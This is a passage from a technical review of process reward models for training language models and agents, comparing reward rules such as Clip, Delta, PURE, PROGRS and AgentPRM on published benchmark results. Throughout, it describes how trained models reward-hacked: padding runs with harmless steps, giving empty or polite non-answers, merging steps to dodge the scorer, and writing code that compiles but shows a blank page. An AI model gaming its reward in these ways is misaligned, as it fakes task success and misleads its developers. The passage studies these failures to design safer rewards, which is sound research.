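With h = 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.6 earns −0.1. No step can earn more than 0, so extra steps cannot raise the total.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁

The last step earns 0 because the outcome reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. In the sum of the step rewards, every score except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is s₁ however long the run is.

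Gao and colleagues first tested the rules on padded solutions they wrote themselves. They took a solution to a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards and added nonsense steps such as "Step done", repeated a middle step, or repeated the final sentence. With raw PRM scores, the first two kinds of padding gave far higher totals than the original solution. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step did not prevent this. With enough repetitions of the final sentence, the padded version scored higher than the original under both that penalty and division by the number of steps. Delta kept the total bounded for the first two kinds of padding, and Clip lowered it further as the padding grew.

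Full training gave the following accuracy on the MATH benchmark:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% |
| Success only | 30.58% |
| Success + raw PRM scores, first epoch | 11.16% |
| Success + normalised PRM scores, second epoch | 29.66% |
| Success + normalised PRM scores, fifth epoch | 12.36% |
| Success + Clip | 30.30% |
| Success + Delta | 30.68% |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

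The other trained models completed five epochs, or passes through the training problems. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it for all five epochs.

The caps added little beyond that. Using both caps beat the success reward alone by 0.86 points on this model. On five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the difference on MATH ranged from a gain of 0.68 points to a loss of 0.42. These results are good evidence that a cap makes a PRM safe to add, but weak evidence that adding one is worthwhile.

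### The refund runs under a cap

With a = 0.1 and a Clip threshold of 0.7, the five refund runs earn:

| Run | Plain addition | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest success | 1.30 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| B, padded success | 2.74 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| C, page reads, no refund | 1.80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D, honest failure | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0 |
| E, fools the outcome check | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

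Extra length no longer raises a run's reward. B earns the same as A, which is an improvement on the gate, where B earned more. C stays more than 0.9 below A however many pages it reads.

But C still outranks D under either rule alone. Clip penalises D for its weak steps but doesn't penalise C, because every read in C scores 0.9. An agent that opened the order page and stopped would also earn 0 and beat D, so Clip can favour giving up over a serious attempt that fails. Under Delta, C ranks higher because its first step scored 0.9 and D's scored 0.8. Applying both rules produces a tie, but only because the total then depends on the first step alone, and neither run's first step falls below the threshold.

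### Potential-based shaping

An older result gives the conditions under which step rewards cannot change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied step rewards built from a potential, which is a number Φ(s) that estimates how promising a situation s is. Moving from s to s′ earns:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it arrives one step later. With γ = 1, the rewards over a run telescope, meaning that each middle term cancels:

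[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

For tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be 0, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ. The shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy gets the same constant added to its total reward, so the best policy stays the best even if the potential is badly wrong.

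Suppose the refund task starts with a potential of 0.2 and reading a page raises it to 0.9. The first read earns 0.7, the next nineteen earn 0, and ending the run adds −0.9. The step rewards in runs A and C therefore both total −0.2. If the final potential did not have to be 0, C's step rewards would total 0.7, more than those of any run that ended with a lower potential.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading of this result by noting that individual steps around a loop can earn positive rewards. The discounted sum of the step rewards still reduces to the same constant, so no policy gains by looping. Conversely, without assumptions about the task, potential differences are the only step rewards of this type guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the reward. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known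 bugs in shaped rewards to step rewards that were not potential differences.

A cap does less than this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a bonus paid at every step from one paid once for a milestone. The per-step bonus can favour longer runs and late finishes. The milestone bonus cannot accumulate, but it can still change which runs the agent prefers. Delta turns a per-step bonus into something close to a milestone bonus.

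Delta telescopes too, so its lack of a guarantee is easy to miss. Suppose the PRM's score for the run so far served as the potential. Step k would earn sₖ − sₖ₋₁, the rise in the score, and with a final potential of 0, the rewards from step k onward would sum to −sₖ₋₁. The agent cannot change that sum at step k, because it depends only on the previous step. Delta subtracts in the other direction, and its rewards from step k onward sum to sₖ, the score of the step the agent is choosing. The −sₖ that would cancel this score has already gone to the step before. As Gao and colleagues prove, every step except the last therefore receives this credit:

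a × sₖ + O

Suppose the refund agent has opened the order page and can either read another page, which scores 0.9, or take the next necessary step, which scores 0.6. If the refund will go through either way, the page read gets a credit of 1.09 and the necessary step gets 1.06. Training therefore favours the page read, after which the agent faces the same choice again. This continues until reading one more page would lower the chance of success by more than 0.03. Runs A and B earn the same total, but a trainer that credits steps separately, as Gao and colleagues' did, can still teach the agent to add unnecessary steps. Clip alone avoids this because the agent must still take the 0.6 step, and delaying it does not reduce its penalty.

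The 1999 guarantee has a drawback in group-based training. If every run on a task starts from the same situation, potential-based rewards add the same constant to each run's total, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. The step scores then have no effect on a run's advantage. They can help a learner that keeps estimates of future reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that such a learner makes the same updates if it receives no shaping rewards and instead starts with the potential added to its estimates. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it cannot benefit in this way.

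*TACO* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, uses the difference between two potentials as its process reward. Each potential is the outcome reward earned by a probe of the agent's current state. The paper cites the 1999 theorem to support this form but claims no guarantee for the whole method, because the method applies the reward to whole runs under GRPO's normalisation and the probe only approximates a state's value.

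### When every success outranks every failure

A cap can still guarantee that passing the outcome check always earns more than failing it. Take the additive reward R = O + a × S, where S is a run's total step reward after the cap and lies between m and M. The worst success earns 1 + a × m and the best failure earns a × M, so every success outranks every failure if:

a × (M − m) < 1

For S between 0 and 1, this means a < 1. Delta satisfies it easily in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a was 0.2.

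Clip has an upper limit of 0 but no fixed lower limit, since every weak step subtracts more. With a = 0.1 and h = 0.7, a run can lose up to 0.07 per step, so a success with fifteen steps that all scored 0 would earn −0.05, less than run C. On long tasks, ordinary scores can also make a success's total negative. A successful run of eighty steps, each scored 0.5, would earn 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Dividing the clipped total by the number of steps would restore a lower limit, but padding would then dilute the penalties, and B would earn more than A (0.9995 against 0.9975).

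Like the gate, a cap ranks individual runs, while training raises an average. Let p be the agent's success rate and s its average step reward over all runs, with S between 0 and 1. Its average reward is p + a × s. A rival with perfect step scores and success rate q earns q + a. The two are equal when:

q = p − a × (1 − s)

The success rate can therefore fall by at most a without lowering the average reward. With a = 0.1, that is ten percentage points, and with Gao and colleagues' weighting it is twenty. The table gives the lowest success rate at which a rival could match an agent whose step scores are all 0:

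| Agent's success rate | Rival under the gate, w = 0.1 | Rival under the cap, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 70% |
| 30% | 27% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |

The two rules permit similar losses on easy tasks, but the cap is much weaker on hard ones, because an agent that never succeeds can still collect up to *a* in step rewards in every run. An agent with a success rate of 10% could abandon the task and lose no reward. A developer who chooses a cap because it provides a signal on hard tasks therefore has to set *a* well below the success rate on those tasks.

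### A cap on reward is not a cap on the update

Under GRPO, setting *a* that low may not help, because the weight cancels in groups where every run has the same outcome. Suppose a group has one run like C and three like D, and all four fail. Plain addition puts C's reward 1.58 above D's. Clip reduces that gap to 0.07, with rewards of 0 and −0.07, and Delta reduces it to 0.01, with rewards of 0.09 and 0.08. But GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so C's advantage is +1.73 and each D run's is −0.58 under all three methods.

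When every run in a group passes, the advantages depend on which runs have equal rewards after the cap. Under Clip or Delta, three runs like A and one like B have equal rewards, so their advantages are all 0 and the padded run is not reinforced. If the fourth run is E instead, its reward is 0.01 higher than the others, which gives it an advantage of +1.73.

The cap works in mixed groups. With the five refund runs in one group, Clip gives C an advantage of −1.15 and A +0.81, compared with +0.43 and −0.18 under plain addition. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, which has no per-task group to normalise over, so their success with a cap doesn't show how it would behave in an all-failed GRPO group.

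### Centring the scores of failed runs

One way to limit the update itself is to add the step scores after GRPO has normalised the outcomes. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method they call PROGRS. It computes each run's advantage from the outcomes alone, then adds a bonus with weight λ:

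- a passing run gets λ × S, where S is the run's step score;
- a failed run gets λ × (S − the average S of the failed runs in its group).

Centring subtracts the average score of a group's failed runs from each failed run's score. A failed run therefore gains only if it scored above that average, and the bonuses for all the failed runs in the group sum to 0.

The researchers illustrate this with a problem about the largest value of a fraction in four variables. The model treated all four as equal and wrongly answered 3/4, but its orderly reasoning scored 0.736. The failed attempts at that problem averaged 0.643, so centring cut the bonus to 0.093. Across all wrong solutions, raw scores averaged about 0.56, which is the bonus a typical wrong answer would get without centring.

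S is close to an average of the PRM's step scores. PROGRS divides a run into windows of three steps and lowers a window's score when the step scores in it vary, on the theory that abrupt changes indicate unstable reasoning. In the refund example, this penalty favours farming. C's twenty identical page reads all get the same score, so C keeps its 0.90, while D drops from an average of 0.55 to 0.36.

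In the group with one C and three D runs, C's bonus is then 0.41 × λ and each D's is −0.14 × λ. The bonuses still push in the wrong direction, but λ no longer cancels out, so with λ = 0.1, C's advantage is 0.04 instead of 1.73. PROGRS also ranks every success above every failure for any λ up to 2, because the gap between the two outcome advantages is at least 2 when the trainer uses the population standard deviation. A failed run can still get a positive advantage. If one run in eight passes, each failure starts at −0.38, and with λ = 1 a single C among six D runs would end at about +0.09.

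Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and compared PROGRS with DAPO trained on outcome rewards alone. With eight runs per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on problems from the 2023 AMC, a school competition, while DAPO reached 68.4% and 48.8%. With sixteen runs per problem, DAPO reached 69.7% and 52.0%.

Removing only the centring lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.9% to 67.8%, slightly below training on outcomes alone. This is the paper's most useful result because both versions used the same PRM and weight. As in *ReCode*'s ablations, the difference came from how the reward used the scores in failed runs.

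Uncentred scores push the agent toward failure in general. Centring removes that push, which explains the seven-point improvement better than reduced noise does. The paper argues that centring only makes the update less noisy and leaves its expected value unchanged, because the term it removes averages to zero. That would be true if the sum covered all sampled runs, but it covers only the failed ones. Making every failed run more likely raises the failure rate, so the term does not average to zero.

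PROGRS also beat four other ways of using the PRM on MATH-500, scoring 74.1% with four runs per problem. The best alternative, adding the scores step by step, reached 65.7%, and centring all runs together, including passing ones, reached 63.8%. According to the text, PROGRS had the best result on all six benchmarks, but centring all runs scored slightly higher on AMC and on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

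Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. PROGRS raised the MATH-500 score from 77.3% to 81.5%, but it scored 57.0% on AMC, below the 66.0% of one of the outcome-only models. PROGRS beat the published results of PROF, the filter from Ye and colleagues, on four of five benchmarks but scored well below it on MinervaMath, with 22.4% against 30.0%. The training set-ups differed, so the comparison with PROF is only indicative.

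PROGRS leaves the scores of passing runs uncentred, because centring them lowered performance in early experiments. Padding a successful run therefore still raises its score. By the paper's formula, B scores 0.82 and A scores 0.76. The trained models did not write noticeably longer solutions, averaging 684 tokens on MATH-500 compared with 674 for DAPO, but their solutions had only about 12 to 18 steps.

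### Penalties on lines of code

*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives feedback on a finer scale than the step. Its main task is writing small web applications in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. The whole program gets a reward based on whether it compiles, how many faults a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) finds, and the marks of two Claude judges, one that reads the code and one that sees a screenshot. Each line's reward then drops by 1 for a compiler error and by 0.02 to 0.5 for a linter warning or error, and the code judge can take 0.1 to 0.3 from each of the three worst lines. Lines up to three away from a penalized line share part of its penalty.

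As with Clip, the line scores are never positive, so the agent can't gain reward from them by writing more code. BoT-GRPO then pools the tokens of all the runs in a group, weights them so that a long run counts no more than a short one, and gives each token its own advantage. If all local scores are between −B and B, they can shift a run's average reward by at most w_s × B, where w_s is their weight. Yang and colleagues advise keeping that limit far below w_g, the weight of the outcome. They acknowledge that their rewards are not potential differences, and they claim to guarantee only that a much worse policy will remain worse.

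They also claim that training still pushes a failed run down and a successful one up, whatever the local scores. This cannot hold when all the runs in a group have the same outcome, because w_s then cancels and the local scores alone determine which tokens training reinforces.

In one ablation, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, with a weight of 3 for a correct answer and Claude Sonnet 4 judging the steps. Changing the step weight from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.0 barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 8.3% and 10.4%. They attribute this to the outcome reward dominating the step rewards. Cancellation is at least as likely an explanation, because many training groups must have had no successes. Even on test problems, with the default step weight of 0.5, about four in five sets of four attempts contained no correct answer.

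Training was faster with the local scores. On React, BoT-GRPO passed a compile rate of 80% by step 40, while GRPO with the same whole-program rewards came close to that rate only near step 90. The reported speed-up was as much as 1.9 times. On AIME, BoT-GRPO answered 9.6% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 6.6% for GRPO. Most configurations had a single training run, so the exact margins are uncertain, and the experiments can't separate the effect of the local scores from that of the length weighting.

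The AIME reward could also encourage the opposite of padding, because it divides each step's score by the number of steps in the solution. By that formula, a correct one-step solution earns a local reward of 0.5 per token, and a correct ten-step solution earns 0.05 per token. An agent could farm reward by merging its steps, as the models in *ScalePRM* did.

Yang and colleagues then removed rewards to find the smallest set that avoids reward hacking. With only the compiler and the linter, the compile rate rose to about 74% while the quality of the pages stagnated. The model learned to write a container, a heading and a few labelled inputs, followed by unclosed attributes and repeated, meaningless words. This code compiled, but the browser showed a blank page. Adding the judge that reads the code, which the researchers consider necessary, fixed this. The screenshot judge improved the pages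 further, but they consider it optional.

Line-level scores from the screenshot judge also had to be either low in weight or clean to keep training stable, and cleaner scores helped more. When the judge rated the screenshot and blamed particular lines in the same call, the compile rate ended 23.6 points below its peak. Reducing the weight to 0.2 cut the drop to 10.8 points. The drop was only 2.0 points when the judge first rated the screenshot without seeing any code, then identified the lines at fault in a separate call. With no line-level screenshot scores at all, the drop was 5.0 points.

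## Scoring a run by its worst step

Clip and Delta limit a sum of step scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores should not be summed at all. Its method, PURE, values a run by its lowest step score, so an agent cannot raise its reward by adding steps.

Their argument starts from a use of PRMs that already works, in which a developer has a model write many answers to a question, scores every step with a PRM, and keeps the answer whose lowest step score is highest. The lowest score is a sensible summary because one wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution. Cheng and colleagues tested their own PRM on 1,024 answers per question, using a close approximation to the lowest score. On the MATH benchmark, the answer chosen with the PRM was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single answer.

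Training against PRMs had gone much less well, and Cheng and colleagues blame a mismatch. Selection uses the minimum, but reinforcement learning maximises the sum. They propose that training should maximise the same quantity as selection, which is the average over runs of:

min(s₁, s₂, …, s_T)

### Credit under a sum and under a minimum

The trainer also has to decide how much credit each step receives. Sum-form credit adds up the scores from each step onward, whereas min-form credit depends on the worst step in the run, step w:

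Gₜ = min(sₜ, …, s_T) if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led the model there. Later steps get 0, because they come too late to change the lowest score.

Run D, the honest failure, shows the difference. PURE's PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, so the table subtracts 0.5 from each of D's:

| Step of run D | Score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
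|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If we ignore the baseline that a trainer would subtract, sum-form credit makes the first step more likely and the attempt to finish less likely. Min-form credit makes all four steps less likely, as a failed outcome check would.

Cheng and colleagues give an example from training, a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with several errors. Under sum-form credit, the planning steps get +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while every solving step gets a negative value. A model trained this way learns to plan and then stop. Under their version of min-form credit, all nine values are negative and none is below −0.32.

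The size of these numbers matters as well as their sign. If step scores lie between −1 and 1, their sum over twenty steps can be anywhere from −20 to 20, and a longer run widens that range. The minimum stays between −1 and 1 however long the run is, and an extra step can lower it but never raise it.

### A softened minimum

PURE implements this rule by rescaling the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone. With τ for a temperature that the developer picks, each score becomes:

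s*ₜ = sₜ × exp(−sₜ/τ) / [exp(−s₁/τ) + … + exp(−s_T/τ)]

The fraction is a weight, and the weights in a run add up to 1. Lower scores get larger weights. As τ approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1, so the sum of the rescaled scores approaches the minimum score. As τ grows, the weights even out and the sum approaches the average score. Cheng and colleagues use τ = 0.1. At that setting, the fourth step of run D has 99% of the weight, and all four credits are within 0.01 of −0.4. At τ = 1, the run's total is −0.03, which hides the error almost completely.

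Padding can still raise a run's score because the minimum is softened. At τ = 0.1, Run A's original scores (0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9) give 0.65, slightly above the true minimum of 0.6. Run B adds sixteen page reads at 0.9. Each has a small weight, but together they raise the score to 0.74, and a hundred would raise it to 0.84. Padding has very little effect when a run contains a clear error, because a score that is lower by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight. It matters in good runs, where the scores are close together. An exact minimum would prevent any gain from this padding, whereas the softened one only reduces it.

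A lower temperature would close most of the gap, but it did not help in an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B. The average score over five benchmarks was 42.8 at τ = 0.01, 45.6 at τ = 0.1 and 42.8 at τ = 1. This evidence is weak because the ablation is labeled as using step scores and outcome rewards together, yet its τ = 0.1 results are identical on every benchmark to those the paper reports elsewhere for step scores alone. One of the two labels is probably wrong.

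### The training runs

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of math solutions as correct or not. They used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty, sampling eight solutions per problem. One version used only step scores, without access to correct answers. Another used only the outcome reward. A mixed version used step scores on every problem and added the outcome reward on a random tenth of them, about 800 problems.

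They used RLOO instead of GRPO. RLOO compares each run with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Step scores only | Outcome only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

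Every model in the table trained with step scores used min-form credit. With sum-form credit, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at about step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to around 30, well below that of the untrained model. Adding the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

With min-form credit and step scores alone, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. At about training step 270, the step reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Every experiment that used only step scores eventually failed this way, while the mixed version remained stable. Cheng and colleagues conclude that algorithmic changes can delay reward hacking but not prevent it when the PRM is the only source of reward.

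The reported score for each run comes from its best checkpoint, with checkpoints saved every 50 steps. The 49.3 for step scores alone therefore comes from a model saved before the collapse, and a developer would need problems with known answers to identify that checkpoint. A developer who has those answers could also use them to provide an outcome reward.

The gain from mixing is also less certain than the averages suggest. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed version beat outcome-only training by an average of 5.0 points, but 4.5 of those came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. The gain in speed is more convincing. On MATH-500, both versions with step scores matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30% as many training steps.

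Later work confirms that summing step scores fails. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO for step scores sums them, and *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested it with an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The model almost completely stopped putting its final answer in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3%, about 36 points below outcome-only training. With the outcome reward added, accuracy was 4.0%.

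### How the models farmed the scores

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models gained step reward without solving the problem.

In the first case, the model thinks about the problem but never solves it. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven headed steps about which identities to apply and how to combine the results, but never calculated anything. Cheng and colleagues attribute this behaviour to sum-form credit, which raises the probability of planning steps even in failed solutions. The video-editing agent of Zhao and colleagues behaved in much the same way, gathering evidence instead of finishing.

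Min-form credit removes that push, but stopping after the plan still gives a higher score. In the complex-number example, subtracting each sum-form value from the one before it recovers the step scores. The lowest score in the whole attempt is −0.70, but a model that stopped after planning would have a minimum of 0.75. Min-form credit makes the model less likely to learn to stop there, because it lowers the probability of the planning steps whenever the solution goes wrong. It would still reinforce a planning-only run if the model happened to produce one.

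In another hack, the model writes its entire solution as a single step. PURE's PRM treats a blank line as the boundary between steps, so the model learned to avoid blank lines. In one such solution, the model set up an isosceles triangle with the wrong side lengths and gave √545 for a median whose length is 30, and the PRM could not score the faulty set-up separately. The cause was the baseline, the group average that the trainer subtracts. An early version subtracted the average step reward once for every step, which penalized a response with more steps relative to a shorter one with the same total reward. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps. Min-form credit did not cause or fix the problem.

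The most common hack with step scores alone was to answer a mathematics problem with an irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with an empty one. The PRM scores each step using only the question and the steps so far. A polite remark contains no mathematical error, and a real solution could still follow it, so the remark scores well even if the reply ends there. When the remark is the only step, that high score is also the minimum.

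Min-form credit does not prevent this and arguably encourages it, because each real step of a solution risks a low score, and a model that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to lower its minimum. Cheng and colleagues regard the hack as unavoidable with PRMs of this type. They use the outcome reward to counter it and suggest that a PRM that writes out its judgement might also help.

This weakens the argument that what works for selection will also work for training. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers works because the answers were attempts to solve the problem, and few if any were empty. Training shifts the model's answers toward whatever the PRM overrates.

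### The refund runs under a minimum

With an exact minimum, the five refund runs earn:

| Run | Lowest step score | Lowest score plus outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest success | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B, padded success | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C, page reads, no refund | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D, honest failure | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E, fools the outcome check | 0.9 | 1.9 |

B gets the same reward as A, so padding a successful run no longer increases its reward. But on step scores alone, C gets a higher reward than A, because reading pages is harmless and issuing a refund involves at least one step that the PRM scores lower. A single read followed by nothing would also get 0.9.

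Adding the outcome reward puts A well ahead of C. But as with a cap, training depends on the average reward over many runs. Suppose an agent produces run A when it succeeds and run D when it fails. At a success rate of p, it receives 0.1 + 1.5 × p on average, while an agent that only reads pages receives 0.9 every time. The first agent receives more on average only if it succeeds more than 53% of the time. Multiplying the minimum by 0.1 before adding it would lower that threshold to about 8%.

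The mixed version of PURE gives even less protection, because it checks the outcome on only a tenth of the problems. If the agent cannot tell which problems those are, its expected outcome reward for a success is 0.1. Run A is then worth 0.7 on average and C is still worth 0.9, so reading pages would earn the agent more even if it could issue every refund. The honest run earns more only if its lowest step score is above 0.8. A good PRM may well score correct mathematics that highly, which would help explain why PURE's mixed training remained stable. In that case, the stability depends on the PRM, and a different one might not provide it.

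### The same method with other scorers

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code with two new PRMs, both built from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained on the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised PRM learned from the dataset's human labels, while the unsupervised one learned from a language model's estimates of where the first error was, without labels or correct answers.

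With the supervised PRM and no outcome reward, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, compared with about 270 for Cheng and colleagues on the same model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred steps. Adding the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the 7B model's collapse. The model began farming reward so quickly that Gadetsky and colleagues could not evaluate it with this PRM.

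Models trained with the unsupervised PRM went much longer without reward hacking. Both Math models completed training on its scores alone with no sign of it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for outcome-only training. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, models trained with either PRM eventually exploited its scores. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated why the unsupervised PRM was more robust but have not fully explained it.

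Their results also count against the claim that a PRM that selects well will train well if training uses the same quantity as selection. When the PRMs picked the best of eight answers, average accuracy was 60.0% with the supervised one and 60.1% with the unsupervised one, yet the two behaved very differently in training. Selection also doesn't have to use the minimum. Gadetsky and colleagues ranked answers by the score of the last step, which worked slightly better in their tests than multiplying the scores together.

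Yang and colleagues compared PURE with other methods on React code. It did about as well as the others at first, but after step 70 the share of programs that compiled fell from about 84% toward 61%. They suggest that PURE's process reward is unbounded. That is hard to reconcile with PURE's use of a minimum, which is meant to keep the reward within the range of the scores. They applied PURE's credit rule to their own training system and step rewards, and they ran it once, so the decline may be due more to that combination than to min-form credit.

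### Why not an average?

An average also stops the reward from growing without limit, and it uses every step score, but an agent can raise it by padding.

The most direct comparison comes from medicine. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. Their method, PROSE, scores each reasoning step with a medical PRM and uses the lowest score as the reward for the whole response. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 8.5 points on one set of exam questions. When they replaced the minimum with an average and changed nothing else, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75.

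Averaging step scores has also worked poorly alongside an outcome reward, as in the blend Ye and colleagues tested. *PRPO* reports that an average-based reward usually did worse than GRPO on two years of AIME problems.

PROSE also guards against empty replies by giving a response 0, whatever its step scores, if a program cannot extract an answer from it. This guard is much easier to apply than an outcome check because it needs no correct answers. Across four datasets, PROSE raised Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 74.0%. But the guard checks only that an answer exists, so a model could still write one safe sentence and guess a letter. For the refund agent, a similar guard might require a closing message, which run C could add in one step without issuing the refund.

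PROSE needs a reasonably capable model. With Qwen3-1.7B, training on the minimum step score gave an average accuracy of 61.4%, while having the PRM pick the best of sixteen answers from the untrained model gave 63.3%. At 4 billion parameters, training did better, with 73.4% against 68.5%. Fan, Pu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can occasionally produce a good answer for the PRM to pick, but cannot yet learn to reason better from the reward.

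### Good steps before a bad one

A minimum ignores most of the PRM's scores. *PRPO* raises this objection and claims more robust results than PURE on all its mathematics datasets. Because only the lowest score counts, a single scoring error can decide the value of a run. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of good steps. A run of four good steps has an 8% chance of at least one such error, and a run of eighty has an 80% chance. A minimum therefore penalises long runs even when the task needs every step, whereas a sum favours them. Agents can also recover from mistakes that would ruin a proof, but a minimum gives them no credit for doing so.

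Min-form credit also gives the good steps before an error the same credit as the error. In the table for run D, the first three steps get −0.4 each, although nothing was wrong with them. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. In the same paper, a model attempted 30 competition problems 32 times each. On eight of the problems, every attempt failed, but the model found a correct answer at least once when it restarted from the correct opening of a failed attempt.

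VPPO instead uses the PRM only to locate the first error, taken to be the first step that scores below 0.8. Every token of a correct solution gets a credit of 1. In an incorrect solution, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's average. The exact step scores no longer matter, so raising one from 0.85 to 0.95 earns no extra credit.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole correct opening, a model still learned to exploit the reward by splitting its work into many small steps. An error in one large step makes all of that step's text count as wrong, but if the model divides the step up, the error falls in a small step near the end and the text before it earns credit. Liu and colleagues then withheld credit from the last part of the opening, up to the length of the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps, though they acknowledge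 that the cut-off is a rule of thumb and that the method still depends on how the model labels its steps.

With this correction, VPPO averaged 35.4% over eight benchmarks on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 33.7% for GRPO and 31.8% for a reward that mixed the outcome with the average step score. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the figures were 38.0%, 36.6% and 35.2%. Liu and colleagues did not compare VPPO with PURE.

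In the refund example, VPPO treats A and B alike because both succeed and neither can earn more than 1. But it has the same weakness as the minimum when a run contains only harmless steps. If neither C nor D issues the refund, C still earns more credit. Every page read in C scores 0.9, so the PRM finds no error and nearly the whole run can earn credit. D's second step scores 0.6, so at most its first step can.

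## Retraining the step scorer or leaving it out

Cheng and colleagues attribute reward hacking with PRMs mainly to summing the scores, yet their models also learned to exploit the PRM under min-form credit. Another view is that the PRM itself is at fault. If it scores page reads too highly, a different credit rule only changes how much reward the agent gets from that error. A developer who accepts this view can keep correcting the PRM as the agent changes, or train without one.

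### Retraining between rounds

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduced AgentPRM, a method that retrains the step scorer, called a process reward model (PRM). The agent played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, with at most 30 actions per task. The agent and the PRM were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters.

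Each round of AgentPRM begins with about 10,000 runs by the current agent. For every action a taken after a history s, the trainer averages the reward that followed in all the runs that passed through that point:

Q(s, a) = average of (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

Without discounting (γ = 1), this value is the share of those runs that ended in success. If ten runs of the refund agent opened the same order page after the same history and six went on to issue the refund, opening the page would get a value of 0.6. Nobody has to label any steps. However, few runs share an exact history for long, so many values are based on a single outcome.

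The PRM learns to predict these values. The trainer then samples pairs of responses at the same point in a task and uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the agent more likely to give the response that the PRM scores higher. A penalty keeps the new agent close to the previous one, because the PRM was trained only on the previous agent's runs and becomes less reliable as the new agent's behaviour moves away from them. The next round starts with fresh runs and a retrained PRM.

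| Agent | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 14.9 |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 14.0 |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 12.6 |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 12.7 |

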